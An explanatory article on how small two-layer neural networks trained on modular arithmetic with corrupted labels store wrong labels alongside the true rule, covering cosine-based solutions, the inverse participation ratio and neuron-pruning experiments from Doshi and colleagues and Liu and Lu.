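# How Neural Networks Memorize Wrong Labels in Modular Arithmetic and Similar Tasks

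## Tasks with wrong labels, and how a network computes the rule

A neural network is a function with many adjustable weights. Training changes the weights step by step until the network's outputs match a set of examples, each of which pairs an input with a label, the answer the network is trained to give. Large sets of examples nearly always contain some wrong labels, known as label noise. A large enough network can reproduce these wrong labels and still answer new questions correctly. This seems odd because the same weights must store both the wrong answers and the rule they contradict.

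It is hard to study how a network memorizes wrong labels using photographs or text, because nobody can write down the exact rule that separates, for example, cats from dogs, so nobody can tell whether a given weight serves the rule or an exception. In modular arithmetic, the rule is exact. Addition modulo 97 keeps only the remainder after division by 97, so 60 + 50 gives 13. A researcher can also list every possible question, and for one kind of small network there is a formula for weights that compute the rule.

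Much of the evidence comes from two studies. In *To Grok or Not to Grok*, Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023) trained small networks on modular arithmetic with 0% to 90% of the training labels corrupted. In *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, Liu and Lu (2026) ran similar experiments with a different type of neuron and about 100 times as many training steps.

### The task and its corrupted labels

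The inputs are pairs $(m,n)$ of integers from 0 to $p-1$, where $p$ is the modulus. This gives $p^2$ possible inputs, or 9,409 for the $p=97$ used by Doshi and colleagues and 12,769 for the $p=113$ used by Liu and Lu. The task is classification, so the network gives each of the $p$ possible answers a score, called a logit, and chooses the one with the highest score. If the right answer is 13, answering 12 is as wrong as answering 80.

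Each input number $m$ is one-hot encoded as a list of $p$ entries, all 0 except for a 1 in position $m$. This encoding doesn't indicate that 5 comes after 4, or even that a 5 in the first slot and a 5 in the second are the same number, so the network has to learn any order it uses from the examples.

The training set is a random share of the pairs, often half, and the rest are held out. Liu and Lu use 50% for training, 20% for validation and 30% for the final test. A network that had only stored its training examples would be right on unseen pairs about one time in $p$. If it had also learned that order does not matter, it could answer roughly half of the unseen pairs from their mirror images, since $(5,3)$ has the same answer as $(3,5)$. Neither method can reach nearly 100% accuracy on unseen pairs, so accuracy that high is good evidence that the network computes the rule.

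Before training, the researcher chooses a fraction $\xi$ (the noise rate) of the training examples and replaces each of their labels with a random number. These labels stay fixed during training, so the network can memorize them, which would be impossible if they were redrawn at every step.

The random draw follows one of two conventions. Doshi and colleagues draw from all $p$ labels, so a "corrupted" example sometimes gets its true label back. (They describe the new label as different from the true one in their introduction, but their later definition does not exclude the true label.) Liu and Lu exclude it. The difference is small at these moduli. With $p=97$, half of the pairs in training and $\xi=0.35$, about 1,647 examples get a random label and about 17 of those are correct by chance, so the real noise rate is 34.6%. Under the first convention, a network that follows the rule everywhere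 will therefore seem to recall about 1% of its corrupted labels.

Under both conventions the noise is symmetric, meaning that no wrong answer is more likely than another. The rule can therefore remain the most common pattern in the data even when most labels are wrong. Liu and Lu still find the rule inside networks trained with 80% noise. At that level, one training label in five equals $m+n$, while any other fixed relation, such as "the sum plus 4", holds for about 0.7% of the labels, so the rule is 28 times as common as any other.

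### Four accuracies

A single training accuracy mixes up things that need to stay apart, so the field in effect uses four numbers:

- accuracy on the clean training examples;
- accuracy on the corrupted examples, scored against the wrong label that the network saw (its recall of the noise);
- accuracy on the same corrupted examples, scored against the true label, which the network never saw for those pairs;
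- accuracy on unseen examples, scored against the true label.

No pair can count toward both the second and the third, since a network gives one answer per pair. The two need not add up to 100%, because a network can also give an answer that is neither the stored label nor the true one. So low recall of the noise does not by itself show that a network follows the rule.

Overall training accuracy is $(1-\xi)$ times the first number plus $\xi$ times the second. This produces a pattern that looks like an error in the plot when one first meets it. In one of the runs of Doshi and colleagues with $\xi=0.35$, training accuracy settles near 65% while accuracy on unseen pairs is 100%. Nothing has gone wrong: the network answers by the rule on all pairs, and on 35% of the training set the rule disagrees with the label. They call this full inversion, because the usual order of training and test accuracy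 is upside down. In idealized form, the main outcomes are:

| Outcome | Clean training examples | Corrupted, against wrong label | Corrupted, against true label | Unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coexistence | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Full inversion | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Memorization only | 100% | 100% | 0% | about 1% |

Real runs are less clear-cut, so Doshi and colleagues classify them by accuracy thresholds. A run counts as coexistence if its accuracy is at least 90% on both training and unseen examples. It counts as full inversion if its accuracy is at least 90% on unseen examples and below $105-100\xi$ percent on training examples, where the extra five points allow for lucky guesses and statistical fluctuation. Partial inversion falls between the two, with the network recalling some of the corrupted labels and giving the true answer for others.

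The fourth accuracy, on unseen examples, can stay near chance long after a network has fit its training set, and then rise to near-perfect. *Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2021) named this effect grokking. In one run from 575-lab's *Grokking on modular addition*, with $p=53$ and no corrupted labels, a small network passed 99% accuracy on its training pairs at epoch 93 (an epoch is one pass through the training set) but passed 90% on the unseen pairs only at epoch 1,637.

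### The network

Both groups use a network with one hidden layer, which the literature calls a two-layer network because it has two layers of weights:

$$f(m,n) = W\,\phi(U e_m + V e_n)$$

Here $e_m$ and $e_n$ are the one-hot inputs, $U$ and $V$ are tables of weights with $N$ rows and $p$ columns, $W$ is a table with $p$ rows and $N$ columns, and $\phi$ is a fixed nonlinear function, the activation. Multiplying a table by a one-hot list just picks out one column. So hidden neuron $k$ looks up one number for the first input, $U_{km}$, and one for the second, $V_{kn}$, adds them, applies $\phi$, and then adds the result, times $W_{qk}$, to the logit of each answer $q$. A neuron therefore amounts to three lists of $p$ numbers: two that set its response to the inputs, and one that sets how far it pushes each answer up or down. (Liu and Lu also add a constant to each logit.)

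Doshi and colleagues use $N=500$ and $p=97$ as their standard settings, so the network has 145,500 weights for about 4,700 training examples, which leaves plenty of room to store exceptions.

The network needs the activation. Without it, each logit would be a function of $m$ plus a function of $n$, and no such sum can peak exactly where $m+n$ equals $q$ on the clock. *Grokking modular arithmetic* (Gromov, 2023) uses squaring, which is about the simplest activation that works. Since $(U+V)^2 = U^2+V^2+2UV$, squaring produces a product of the two looked-up numbers, which is the only part that depends on both inputs.

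### The solution in cosines

Gromov wrote down weights that solve the task. Every neuron has a frequency $\sigma$, a whole number that counts how often its wave rises and falls as the input goes once round the clock, and two phases $s$ and $t$, which fix where its waves start. Its three lists are

$$U_{km} = A\cos\left(\tfrac{2\pi\sigma m}{p}+s\right),\quad V_{kn} = A\cos\left(\tfrac{2\pi\sigma n}{p}+t\right),\quad W_{qk} = A\cos\left(\tfrac{2\pi\sigma q}{p}+s+t\right)$$

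Each neuron has its own random phases $s$ and $t$. The only constraint is that the output phase, in the last list, equals the sum of the two input phases. The factor $A$ sets only the size of the logits. Doshi and colleagues print it as $(2/N)^{-1/3}$, but the exponent has the wrong sign, because the output contains the product of three factors of $A$, which must equal $2/N$ in their derivation. Their follow-up, *Grokking Modular Polynomials* (2024), gives a general formula that reduces to the correct value, $A=(2/N)^{1/3}$, for two inputs.

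To see why these weights add, write $x$, $y$ and $z$ for the three angles inside the cosines. Apart from the factor $A^3$, the neuron contributes $(\cos x+\cos y)^2\cos z$ to the logit of answer $q$. School trigonometry turns this into a sum of plain cosines:

$$\tfrac12\cos(x+y-z)+\tfrac12\cos(x+y+z)+\tfrac12\cos(x-y-z)+\tfrac12\cos(x-y+z)$$
$$+\,\tfrac14\cos(2x-z)+\tfrac14\cos(2x+z)+\tfrac14\cos(2y-z)+\tfrac14\cos(2y+z)+\cos z$$

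Now put the phases back in. In the very first term they cancel, because $s+t-(s+t)=0$, and what remains is

$$\tfrac12\cos\left(\tfrac{2\pi\sigma(m+n-q)}{p}\right)$$

Each of the other eight terms has a leftover phase, such as $2s$ in $\cos(x-y+z)$ or $s-t$ in $\cos(2x-z)$.

One neuron therefore can't identify the right answer on its own, because the eight unwanted terms swamp the wanted one. Summing over many neurons solves this. At the right answer, where $m+n-q$ is 0 or a multiple of $p$, the wanted term equals $\tfrac12$ for every neuron whatever its frequency, so its sum grows in proportion to $N$. The unwanted terms have random phases and are as often negative as positive, so their sum grows only like $\sqrt N$. With the scaling above, the right answer gets a logit of about 1 and the unwanted terms add an error of typical size $2/\sqrt N$, which is roughly 0.09 for 500 neurons. For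 50 neurons the error would be 0.28, and with 96 wrong answers competing on each of thousands of questions, a wrong answer would often get the highest logit.

We still need to check that the wanted terms favour only the right answer. If $p=7$, $m=3$ and $n=5$, the sum is 8, so the answer should be 1. There are only three distinct frequencies, because at whole-number points a cosine of frequency 4 takes the same values as one of frequency 3, and likewise 5 matches 2 and 6 matches 1. The table gives $\cos(2\pi\sigma(8-q)/7)$ for each candidate answer $q$.

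| Answer $q$ | $\sigma=1$ | $\sigma=2$ | $\sigma=3$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.623 | −0.223 | −0.901 | −½ |
| **1** | 1 | 1 | 1 | **3** |
| 2 | 0.623 | −0.223 | −0.901 | −½ |
| 3 | −0.223 | −0.901 | 0.623 | −½ |
| 4 | −0.901 | 0.623 | −0.223 | −½ |
| 5 | −0.901 | 0.623 | −0.223 | −½ |
| 6 | −0.223 | −0.901 | 0.623 | −½ |

All three waves peak at the right answer. At every other answer, they take the same three values in a different order, and these sum to −½. For any odd prime $p$, the sum is $(p-1)/2$ at the right answer and −½ at every other answer.

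The table also shows that the extra frequencies widen the margin between the right answer and the wrong ones. The column for $\sigma=1$ already ranks the right answer first, with 1 against 0.623. For $p=97$, however, the two closest wrong answers would score 0.998 on that frequency, and a very small error could put one of them ahead. With all 48 frequencies, the right answer scores 48 and each wrong answer scores −½. A network of 500 neurons can hold about ten neurons per frequency, each with its own phases, and this repetition cancels the unwanted terms. Gromov points out that a wider network in this solution has more copies of the same features rather than new ones.

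### Whether training finds it

Gromov found that networks trained on clean labels develop cosine-like weights, like those in the formula, whether they are trained with plain gradient descent or with AdamW, a common adaptive optimizer. The difference between the output phase and the sum of the input phases clusters tightly around zero. Trained networks also reach perfect accuracy at smaller widths than networks built from the formula, presumably because training can adjust the phases until the unwanted terms cancel, whereas the formula relies on chance to cancel them.

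This solution also appears in another architecture. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) analyzed a one-layer transformer, a small version of the type of network used in chatbots, that had learned modular addition. It too represents each number as a rotation around a circle and combines the rotations with trigonometric identities.

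*Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* (2024) gives a partial theoretical explanation of why networks learn periodic weights. It analyzes networks with the largest possible margin, meaning the largest gap between the score of the right answer and that of the highest-scoring wrong answer for weights of a given overall size. If such a network is wide enough, each neuron uses exactly one frequency and every frequency has at least one neuron. For two inputs and $p=97$, a width of 384 is enough. The theorem does not prove that an actual training run produces such a network.

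Practical networks usually apply ReLU instead of squaring. ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. Gromov found experimentally, but did not prove, that the same cosine weights also solve the task with ReLU if the network is wider. Roughly, this works because ReLU is half the identity plus half the absolute value, and the absolute value, like the square, treats positive and negative inputs alike. Taking the absolute value of $\cos x+\cos y$ produces the wanted $\cos(x+y)$ along with weaker waves at multiples of that frequency. These waves keep a leftover phase and average out over many neurons, as before.

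Networks trained with ReLU from the start learn a solution similar to Gromov's. Liu and Lu extracted the strongest frequency from each neuron of such networks, trained with corrupted labels, and found that the phases approximately obey the same sum rule. The weights are shaped more like a square wave than a pure cosine, which affects where the network can store wrong labels.

The same solution works for multiplication if we represent each nonzero number by an exponent. Modulo a prime, every number except 0 is a power of one well-chosen base, so multiplying numbers amounts to adding their exponents. Modulo 7, for example, the base can be 3. Since 3 is $3^1$ and 5 is $3^5$, their product is $3^6$, which equals 1, the remainder when 15 is divided by 7. *Grokking Modular Polynomials* gives the corresponding weights, with cosines that depend on the exponents. Doshi and colleagues got almost the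 same results with corrupted labels on multiplication as on addition.

However, networks fail to learn some arithmetic rules. On $n^3+nm^2+m$, the accuracy of Gromov's networks on unseen pairs never rose above 1%, even with 90% of all pairs in the training set. A network can only memorize the labels for such a task, as it would random labels.

### Measuring how periodic a neuron is

If the rule sits in cosines, one can look for it neuron by neuron. Any list of $p$ numbers is a sum of waves, and the discrete Fourier transform gives the strength of each one. Write $\tilde u_\nu$ for the strength of frequency $\nu$ in a list of weights $u$. The inverse participation ratio, which Gromov borrowed from condensed-matter physics, is

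$$\text{IPR}(u)=\frac{\sum_\nu |\tilde u_\nu|^4}{\left(\sum_\nu |\tilde u_\nu|^2\right)^2}$$

Let $r_\nu$ be the share of the total power (the sum of the squared strengths) that falls on frequency $\nu$. The IPR can then be written as the sum of the $r_\nu^2$, the same calculation economists use to measure how concentrated a market is. Doshi and colleagues compute the IPR for each of a neuron's three lists and take the average.

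At one extreme, the spectrum is flat, so each of the $p$ frequencies has a share of $1/p$ and the score is $p\times(1/p)^2=1/p$, or about 0.01 for $p=97$. Random weights score slightly higher, near $2/p$, because their spectrum is uneven by chance.

At the other extreme, the list is a pure cosine. The standard transform of a cosine with frequency $k$ has two equal peaks, at $k$ and $p-k$, because these two frequencies describe the same wave on whole-number points. The score is $\tfrac14+\tfrac14=\tfrac12$ if we count the peaks separately, since each has half of the power, and 1 if we count them as a single frequency with all of the power.

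Doshi and colleagues do not say whether their histograms of neurons by IPR count the frequencies $k$ and $p-k$ once or separately. They give the range of the score as $1/p$ to 1, but that range holds for any list of $p$ numbers, so it fits either method. Their follow-up uses the same formula and gives the exact cosine solution a score of 1, which is possible only if $k$ and $p-k$ count once. The earlier histograms most likely follow the same practice. Other researchers count the two separately. In *Grokking vs. Learning* (2025), networks whose neurons mostly have a single frequency have an average IPR of around ½, as separate counting would give.

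If we ignore any constant offset in the weights, single counting exactly doubles every score, so the ranking of neurons within a network stays the same. The choice of convention matters only when comparing cut-offs between papers, because a cut-off of 0.4 under the other convention is 0.8 under single counting.

A more serious limitation is that the IPR measures each list separately. Three perfect cosines therefore get the top score even when their frequencies don't match or their phases break the sum rule, although they then contribute nothing useful to the answer.

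A low IPR also does not prove that a neuron stores wrong labels. *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (2026) describes a single neuron trained on ordinary modular addition. From some starting weights, which are not vanishingly rare, training stalls at a spike on the number 0. A spike contains all frequencies equally, so its IPR is close to the minimum. The claim that low-IPR neurons memorize is therefore a hypothesis about trained networks, not part of the definition. Doshi and colleagues tested it by deleting neurons in order of their IPR.

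## What storing a wrong label demands of the network

Suppose part of a network already computes the rule. We can then work out what the rest has to do before looking at a single trained weight. Write the logits as

$$f(m,n)=g(m,n)+h(m,n)$$

where $g$ gives the true answer a logit of 1 and every other answer 0, which is roughly what the cosine solution does, and $h$ is whatever remains. This is only bookkeeping, since any network's output splits this way. The neurons that produce $g$ and $h$ may be different ones or the same ones.

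### Subtracting the true answer and adding the wrong one

Take the pair (60, 50) modulo 97, whose true answer is 13, and suppose its corrupted label is 80. For the network to match its labels exactly, $h$ must have these values:

- on this corrupted pair, −1 for the answer 13, +1 for the answer 80, and 0 for the other 95 answers;
- on clean training pairs, 0 for every answer;
- on unseen pairs, anything at all, because the training loss does not depend on them.

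An exact match minimizes the squared-error loss, which Doshi and colleagues use. Liu and Lu use cross-entropy loss, which depends only on the differences between logits. With that loss, and for accuracy under any loss, $h$ only needs to raise the logit for 80 by more than 1 relative to the logit for 13 and keep it above the rest. A network could give 80 a logit of 2 without lowering the logit for 13.

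Trained networks seem to do something in between. Doshi and colleagues plotted the logits for four corrupted examples and found two peaks, one at the wrong label and one at the true answer. In a network that has memorized the noise, the peak at the wrong label is the higher of the two. The subtraction may stay incomplete because matching every logit exactly is much harder than getting the highest logit right on each pair. With $p=97$ and half of the pairs in training, an exact match would fix 97 logits on each of about 4,700 pairs, or some 456,000 numbers, and the network has only 145,500 weights.

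With 500 neurons, the unwanted terms of the cosine solution do not cancel completely. Doshi and colleagues find that, with little or no regularization, the low-IPR neurons cancel these leftover terms as well as storing wrong labels. In practice, then, $h$ is only approximately zero on clean pairs, and some of the correction it makes there also helps on unseen pairs. This correction affects the loss much more than the accuracy, which depends only on the largest logit.

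### Why the errors fall on unseen pairs

If $g$ is right everywhere, the network can get an unseen pair wrong only if $h$ raises some wrong answer for that pair by more than 1 relative to the true one. Training does not directly prevent this.

$h$ is not zero on the unseen pairs by default, either. A hidden neuron has a weight for each input number, but none for the pair (60, 50). If training changes the neuron's weight for a first input of 60, its response changes on all 97 pairs that begin with 60. In total, 192 other pairs have 60 first or 50 second, and about half of them are unseen. The loss penalizes the side effects only on the training pairs, so they remain on the unseen ones.

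Memorizing does not necessarily cause such side effects. *What Interpolators Store and What They Express* (2026) distinguishes the label noise a learner stores from the noise that shows up in its predictions on new inputs. It describes a learner that returns the stored label for any input it has seen before and otherwise takes a majority vote among similar training examples. This learner stores all of the noise, but the share that affects its predictions on new inputs goes to zero as the data grow. In the notation above, its $h$ vanishes outside the training set.

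Some models closer to neural networks come near this ideal. *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová, 2026) solves a model in which some labels follow a rule and the rest are random. A linear classifier can't do well on both at any strength of regularization. A very wide network with a fixed random first layer can, if it has a suitable activation, because the linear part of its response carries the rule and the nonlinear part stores the exceptions. This works because the inputs are long lists of random numbers, so two different inputs have almost nothing in common, and the nonlinear part responds strongly only when an input is compared with itself. Pairs in modular arithmetic overlap much more, since each shares one of its two numbers with 192 others, so we should expect more leakage than in the solvable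 model.

The leakage probably also varies from one network to the next. Attri and Guth (2026), in *Memorization in image classification*, trained 20 image classifiers on the same images with the same random labels, varying only the starting weights. The classifiers agreed almost perfectly on the training images, but on unseen images they grew more confident and disagreed more as training went on. Because the labels were entirely random, there was no rule to learn, so the result applies only to $h$, not $g$. If networks trained on the same corrupted table also disagree in this way, averaging their logits should cancel much of $h$ and leave the rule.

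A rough calculation suggests that leakage does little harm until it passes a certain size, after which accuracy drops steeply. Suppose that on unseen pairs $h$ adds an independent, normally distributed error to each of the 97 logits. An error of typical size 0.2 would make the network wrong on about 1% of unseen pairs, 0.3 on about 22%, and 0.4 on about half. The exact correction on a corrupted pair, one −1 and one +1, has a root-mean-square size of 0.14 across the 97 answers. Leakage of that size on every unseen pair would cause almost no errors if it were spread evenly over the answers. Real leakage need not be even or independent, but the calculation makes it less surprising that a network can store wrong labels and still answer unseen pairs correctly.

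The training labels alone do not determine which outcome occurs. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, trained two-layer networks on modular addition with 10% noise and varied only the weight decay, which shrinks all weights a little at every step. Without weight decay, the network fit all clean and corrupted labels and scored 0% on unseen pairs. With a weight decay of 0.0001, it fit almost all of the same labels and scored almost 100% on unseen pairs. Accuracy alone can't show whether $h$ outweighed $g$ in the failed run or the rule never formed.

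### The storage budget

The figures in this part for how much a network has to store are calculated, not measured. They assume the standard setting of Doshi and colleagues, with $p=97$, half of the pairs in training, $\xi=0.35$ and 500 hidden neurons.

About 1,630 of the roughly 4,700 training pairs have a wrong label. Each wrong label is one of 96 possibilities, so it takes $\log_2 96\approx 6.6$ bits to specify, or roughly 10,700 bits for all of them. The network also has to store which pairs are corrupted. There are about $2^{4400}$ ways to choose 1,630 pairs out of 4,700, so this takes another 4,400 bits. The total is about 15,100 bits, and the network has 145,500 weights, so it needs to store about a tenth of a bit per weight.

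That is well below the network capacities measured so far. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, trained small transformers on random labels and estimated a capacity of about 0.785 bits per weight. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) estimates 3.5 to 3.6 bits per weight for small language models, based on the most that a model memorized across datasets of different sizes. At the lower estimate, 145,500 weights could hold about 114,000 bits, and the wrong labels would take up 13% of that. Neither estimate comes from a two-layer network of the kind discussed here, so the comparison is rough at best.

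Storing all 4,700 training labels as if they were random would take about 31,000 bits, which the network could also hold easily, so lack of space does not force it to learn the rule. Song and Ye similarly found that, with clean labels, some of their small transformers learned modular division without any delay, although by their estimate these models had room to memorize the whole training set. Storing the rule plus its exceptions takes about half as many bits here, but the saving shrinks as noise grows, to only about 9% at 80% noise.

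Lack of space also doesn't explain errors on unseen pairs. To keep its memorized exceptions from affecting any of these pairs, the network would have to pick out the 1,630 exceptions from all 9,409 pairs instead of from the 4,700 in training. This takes about 1,900 extra bits, which is little compared with the network's capacity.

A network has fewer neurons than weights. The simplest way to store wrong labels would use one neuron for each, which is possible with ReLU. For the pair (60, 50), the neuron's first list is +1 at 60 and −1 elsewhere, and its second list is +1 at 50 and −1 elsewhere. The two values sum to 2 on that pair and to 0 or −2 on every other pair, so after ReLU the neuron is active only on (60, 50). Its output list can then lower the score for 13 and raise the score for 80 without affecting other pairs. With squaring, this takes two neurons. If $u$ is nonzero only at 60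 and $v$ only at 50, then $(u+v)^2-(u-v)^2=4uv$ is nonzero only when both inputs match.

But 1,630 wrong labels among 500 neurons is more than three per neuron, even if the rule needs no neurons. A network of this width therefore cannot use a separate neuron for each wrong label, and each neuron must help store several. This sharing makes it harder to keep $h$ at zero elsewhere. The count does not rule out one neuron per wrong label in much wider networks, such as the 5,000-neuron ones that Doshi and colleagues also trained.

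### An early experiment with outliers

In an appendix to the first paper on grokking, Power and colleagues found that networks can store exceptions. They replaced the answers to $k$ training equations with the answers to $k$ other training equations. They tried values of $k$ from 0 to 3,000, using a transformer with about 400,000 weights outside its embeddings.

They considered two possible outcomes. The network might lack the capacity to fit the outliers and apply the rule to them instead, or it might fit them but fail to generalize because the function had become too complicated. Every run reached 100% training accuracy, so the network always fit the outliers, and their number had little effect on how long this took. Up to 1,000 outliers did little harm to generalization, but with more, the network had to train on a larger share of the table to learn the rule.

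Power and colleagues concluded that their network had far more capacity than it needed to memorize the labels. The bit count supports this, since storing even 3,000 outliers takes about 20,000 bits, or a twentieth of a bit per weight. Their networks never corrected the outliers, but this was because of their settings. Doshi and colleagues later got a different network to correct them, an outcome called full inversion, by using stronger regularization.

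### A network that cannot store the noise

A network can have plenty of weights and still be unable to store a given set of wrong labels. Liu and Lu showed this by tying the first-layer weights so that $U=V$. Each neuron then adds the same two numbers for $(a,b)$ as for $(b,a)$, so the network must give both pairs the same answer. This doesn't affect the rule, because addition is symmetric. But random noise can give (60, 50) and (50, 60) different labels, and the network cannot store both.

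The tied network failed to fit all of the wrong labels, coexistence did not appear, and accuracy on unseen pairs varied irregularly as the network got wider. With half of the pairs in training and 30% noise, about half of the corrupted pairs have their mirror image in the training set, nearly always with a different label. If the network fits every clean label, we estimate that it can recall at most about 58% of the corrupted ones, however wide it is. When it memorizes a wrong label for a pair whose mirror image is unseen, it must get the mirror image wrong too, so $h$ is no longer free on those unseen pairs.

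Liu and Lu then made the noise symmetric by giving both orders of each corrupted pair the same wrong label. Above a certain width, the tied network memorized all the wrong labels, and its accuracy on unseen pairs improved with size. This is good evidence that the form of the function, not the number of weights, had prevented memorization. With the original, asymmetric noise, stronger weight decay also helped by making the network ignore the wrong labels.

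### Three ways to do the job

So far, $h$ could be anywhere in the network. The three main candidate locations would lead to different results when a researcher deletes or replaces parts of a trained network.

| Where the wrong labels are stored | What should bring back the true answers | What damage to the rule should do to recall of wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| In separate neurons | Deleting those neurons | Little |
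| In extra components of the neurons that compute the rule | Deleting those components from each neuron's weights, but not deleting whole neurons | Lower it if whole neurons go, but not if only the rule's components go |
| In a late stage that overrides a finished answer | Switching off the late stage | Lower it, if the late stage depends on that answer |

If separate neurons compute the rule and $h$, deleting the rule neurons would leave only $h$. The network would still give the corrupted pairs their wrong labels, because $h$ favours those labels by itself. On the clean training pairs, where $h$ is about zero, it would do little better than guess. If it still answered the clean pairs correctly, that would mean the remaining neurons had stored the whole training set, not just the exceptions.

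When the same neurons store both the rule and the wrong labels, the natural way to separate them is to split each neuron's weights by frequency. If the rule occupies one frequency in each neuron and the wrong labels occupy the rest, filtering out those other frequencies should restore the true answers, which pruning whole neurons cannot do. The separation can't be perfect, because the activation function mixes the frequencies. For example, squaring a sum of components produces cross terms that depend on both the rule and the wrong labels.

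A network needs more than two layers to compute the true answer first and then override it with the wrong label. In a two-layer network, all neurons contribute to the logits in a single step, so no answer is complete before then. In a deeper network, one could read the true answer from an intermediate layer, even on a corrupted example the network has memorized. *Reason to Rote* (2025) reports this in transformers trained on reasoning tasks with noisy labels.

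## Neurons that memorize and can be pruned

The simplest of the three possibilities is that some neurons compute the rule and others store the wrong labels. Doshi and colleagues proposed that two-layer networks with squaring work this way and that the IPR distinguishes the two groups. High-IPR neurons would carry the rule, since the cosine solution gives each neuron a single frequency, and low-IPR neurons would carry the corrupted labels. Random labels have no period, so nothing pushes the weights that store them toward a periodic pattern.

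The hypothesis would be wrong if every neuron contributed to both memorization and generalization, in which case the IPRs would probably form one broad peak. It would also be wrong if the neurons fell into two groups that were unrelated to these two functions. A histogram of the IPRs can test for the single peak, but only deleting neurons can show what each group does.

### The IPR histograms

The networks have the standard settings: $p=97$, 500 hidden neurons, squaring as the activation, squared-error loss, half of the pairs in training and $\xi=0.35$. Doshi and colleagues trained them with AdamW for 2,000 steps, using the whole training set at every step. A weight decay of 0 gave coexistence, 5 gave partial inversion and 15 gave full inversion.

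Before training, the weights were random, so every neuron had a low IPR. Training on clean labels with a weight decay of 5 shifted the distribution to high values. With 35% noise and no weight decay, the final distribution had one peak at low IPR and another at high IPR. Stronger weight decay shrank the low peak, which had almost disappeared in the full-inversion network.

Doshi and colleagues conclude from the two peaks that the network uses a distinct and independent subnetwork for each job. The histogram alone can't support this, because the low peak could in principle consist of idle neurons. A neuron that training has barely changed also has a low IPR, since its weights are still close to random.

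### Removing neurons in two orders

Deleting a neuron should damage recall if it stores labels but changes nothing if it is idle. Doshi and colleagues deleted neurons one at a time from the coexistence network, which scored near 100% on both training and unseen pairs. They did this once in order of increasing IPR and once in order of decreasing IPR, tracking accuracy on the unseen pairs, the clean training pairs and the corrupted pairs.

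In the lowest-first run, recall of the wrong labels fell steadily, while accuracy on clean training pairs and on unseen pairs stayed high. Overall training accuracy levelled off at around $100(1-\xi)$ percent, which is 65% here. The clean pairs alone account for that 65%, so recall of the wrong labels must have dropped to almost nothing.

A caption in the paper's appendix gives the same $100(1-\xi)$ percent for accuracy on the corrupted pairs alone. The two statements can't both be right, because 65% accuracy on those pairs would put overall training accuracy at about 88%, and the caption is probably the mistake.

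In the highest-first run, by contrast, accuracy on unseen pairs and on clean training pairs declined, while recall of the wrong labels stayed high. Doshi and colleagues later extended the run until no neurons were left, and recall of the wrong labels lasted longer than accuracy on the clean ones. The low-IPR neurons therefore seem to store mainly the wrong labels. If they had memorized the whole training set, accuracy on the clean labels should have lasted just as long.

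Either run alone would be weak evidence. Pruning the lowest-IPR neurons first made recall of random labels fail before the rule did, but this could happen if any damage destroyed recall first. Pruning the highest-IPR neurons first made the rule fail before recall, which rules out that explanation. Neuropsychologists call this pattern a double dissociation and use it to argue that two abilities depend on different parts of the brain. The pattern also means that idle neurons can't explain the low peak, although some low-IPR neurons may still be idle.

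### Recall depends on which logit is higher

The neurons that remain in the lowest-first run may still contain traces of the wrong labels. A network recalls a wrong label only if that label's logit is higher than the true answer's, so recall can disappear while much of the stored label remains.

The pair (60, 50) from the earlier example has true answer 13 and corrupted label 80. The rule part $g$ gives 13 a logit of 1. The numbers for the memorized part $h$ are invented, but they have the two-peaked shape that Doshi and colleagues found in the logits of corrupted pairs.

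| State of the network | Logit for 13 | Logit for 80 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong $h$ (−0.4 and +0.8), intact | 0.60 | 0.80 | 80 |
| Strong $h$, one third of it deleted | 0.73 | 0.53 | 13 |
| Weak $h$ (−0.3 and +0.6), intact | 0.70 | 0.60 | 13 |
| Weak $h$, half of $g$ deleted | 0.20 | 0.60 | 80 |

In the second row, the network has lost only a third of its memorized correction but already outputs the true answer. If every corrupted pair behaved this way, recall would drop to zero with two thirds of $h$ still in place.

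The last two rows correspond to a result from the partial-inversion network, which recalls only some of its wrong labels. When Doshi and colleagues deleted its high-IPR neurons first, accuracy on unseen pairs fell, as expected, but recall of the wrong labels rose. The network had stored wrong labels that it did not output until the deletion removed neurons that pushed the output more strongly toward the true answers. The intact network's logits fit this explanation, since the peaks at the wrong label and the true answer had similar heights.

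In the full-inversion network, recall rose only slightly, near the end of the run. The network had few low-IPR neurons, and its peak at the wrong label was visible but much lower than its peak at the true answer.

Pruning in the two orders shows that the high-IPR neurons are enough to apply the rule and that the low-IPR neurons are enough to recall the wrong labels. It does not show whether the high-IPR neurons also hold a weaker copy of some wrong labels. Testing that would require removing the rule from those neurons without deleting them.

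### The low-IPR neurons also affect the loss

Loss on unseen pairs is a better test than accuracy of whether the stored labels do any harm in the coexistence network, because accuracy there is already at its ceiling. When Doshi and colleagues deleted the low-IPR neurons of the partial-inversion network, the loss on unseen pairs at first fell, and it rose only after the deletions reached the periodic neurons. The stored labels had therefore been distorting the logits on unseen pairs, but not by enough to change many answers.

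The highest-first run on the same network gives a second sign of this. After the periodic neurons were gone, deleting the memorizing ones lowered the loss on unseen pairs again. With no neurons left, every logit is 0, and the squared error on a pair, summed over the answers, is 1. A network that contains only $h$ produces nonzero logits that are mostly unrelated to the true answer on unseen pairs, so its squared error there is higher, at about 1 plus the sum of the squared logits.

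The effect was less consistent in the coexistence network, where deleting low-IPR neurons made the loss on unseen pairs both fall and rise during the first half of the run. Doshi and colleagues attribute this to two competing effects of deletion, which removes harmful memorization but also removes the neurons' correction of the unwanted cosine terms. With strong weight decay, the periodic neurons cancel these terms instead, through small secondary peaks in their spectra. The researchers leave the details of both mechanisms to future work.

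The low-IPR neurons in these runs therefore mainly memorize, and "memorizing neuron" is a fair name for them. In the coexistence network they also help compute the rule, whose logits are less exact without them, so the subnetworks are less independent than the histogram suggested.

### How many neurons can go

Doshi and colleagues also asked how many low-IPR neurons a network can lose before it stops generalizing. They trained networks with 500 to 10,000 neurons on the same noisy task, with a weight decay of 1, and repeated each experiment with 40 random seeds. The number of neurons a network needed to keep generalizing grew more slowly than its width, so wider networks could lose a larger share of their neurons.

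The share of neurons that can be removed is more an upper limit on the share that memorize than an estimate of it. A wide network has many copies of each rule neuron and can lose some of them without giving wrong answers. Some of the removable neurons may also be idle.

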